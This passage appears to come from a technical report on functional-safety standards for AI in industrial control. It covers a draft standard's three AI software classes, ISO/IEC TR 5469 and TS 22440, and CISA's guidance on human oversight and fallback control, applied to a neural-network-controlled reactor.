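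BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope of part 1, which sorts AI software into three technology classes. Roughly, engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III. The draft applies to class I and, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. For class III, it states only that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. If this wording is kept, a company that wanted to put a neural network inside the SIS would first have to show that the network belongs in class I or II.

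ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in designing one, and in equipment that a non-AI safety function keeps safe. The reactor is an example of the third, since its network sits outside the SIS. TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. TS 22440 is meant to set them, and the abstract in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the same three uses. TS 22440 was unfinished in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists part 3, on examples of application, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April.

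Government cybersecurity agencies have gone further in addressing day-to-day operation. CISA, the American agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025, having written it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other bodies. This voluntary guidance covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. It also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and make sure the plant can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

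The advice about a human in the loop suits slow or advisory systems better than the reactor. The network sends a command every minute, and an operator who had to approve 1,440 commands a day would soon approve them without looking. The joint fault is also too fast for operators to stop. CISA acknowledges that problems in active systems can escalate before operators notice them, and warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Losing that skill would weaken a protection layer the team has already counted. If operators missed three alarms in ten instead of one, runaways from a loss of coolant would become three times as frequent, even with the same equipment.

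CISA considers it vital for owners to understand the states in which an AI system can fail to give accurate results, but nobody can list all of those states for a network with twelve inputs. Owners can more easily follow its guidance to add the new failure states, and ways to bypass or replace the AI system, to their existing safety procedures. For the reactor, they would add the failure state "controller sends any command", which needs no list of states, and a written procedure for running the plant on the fallback controller after a trip.
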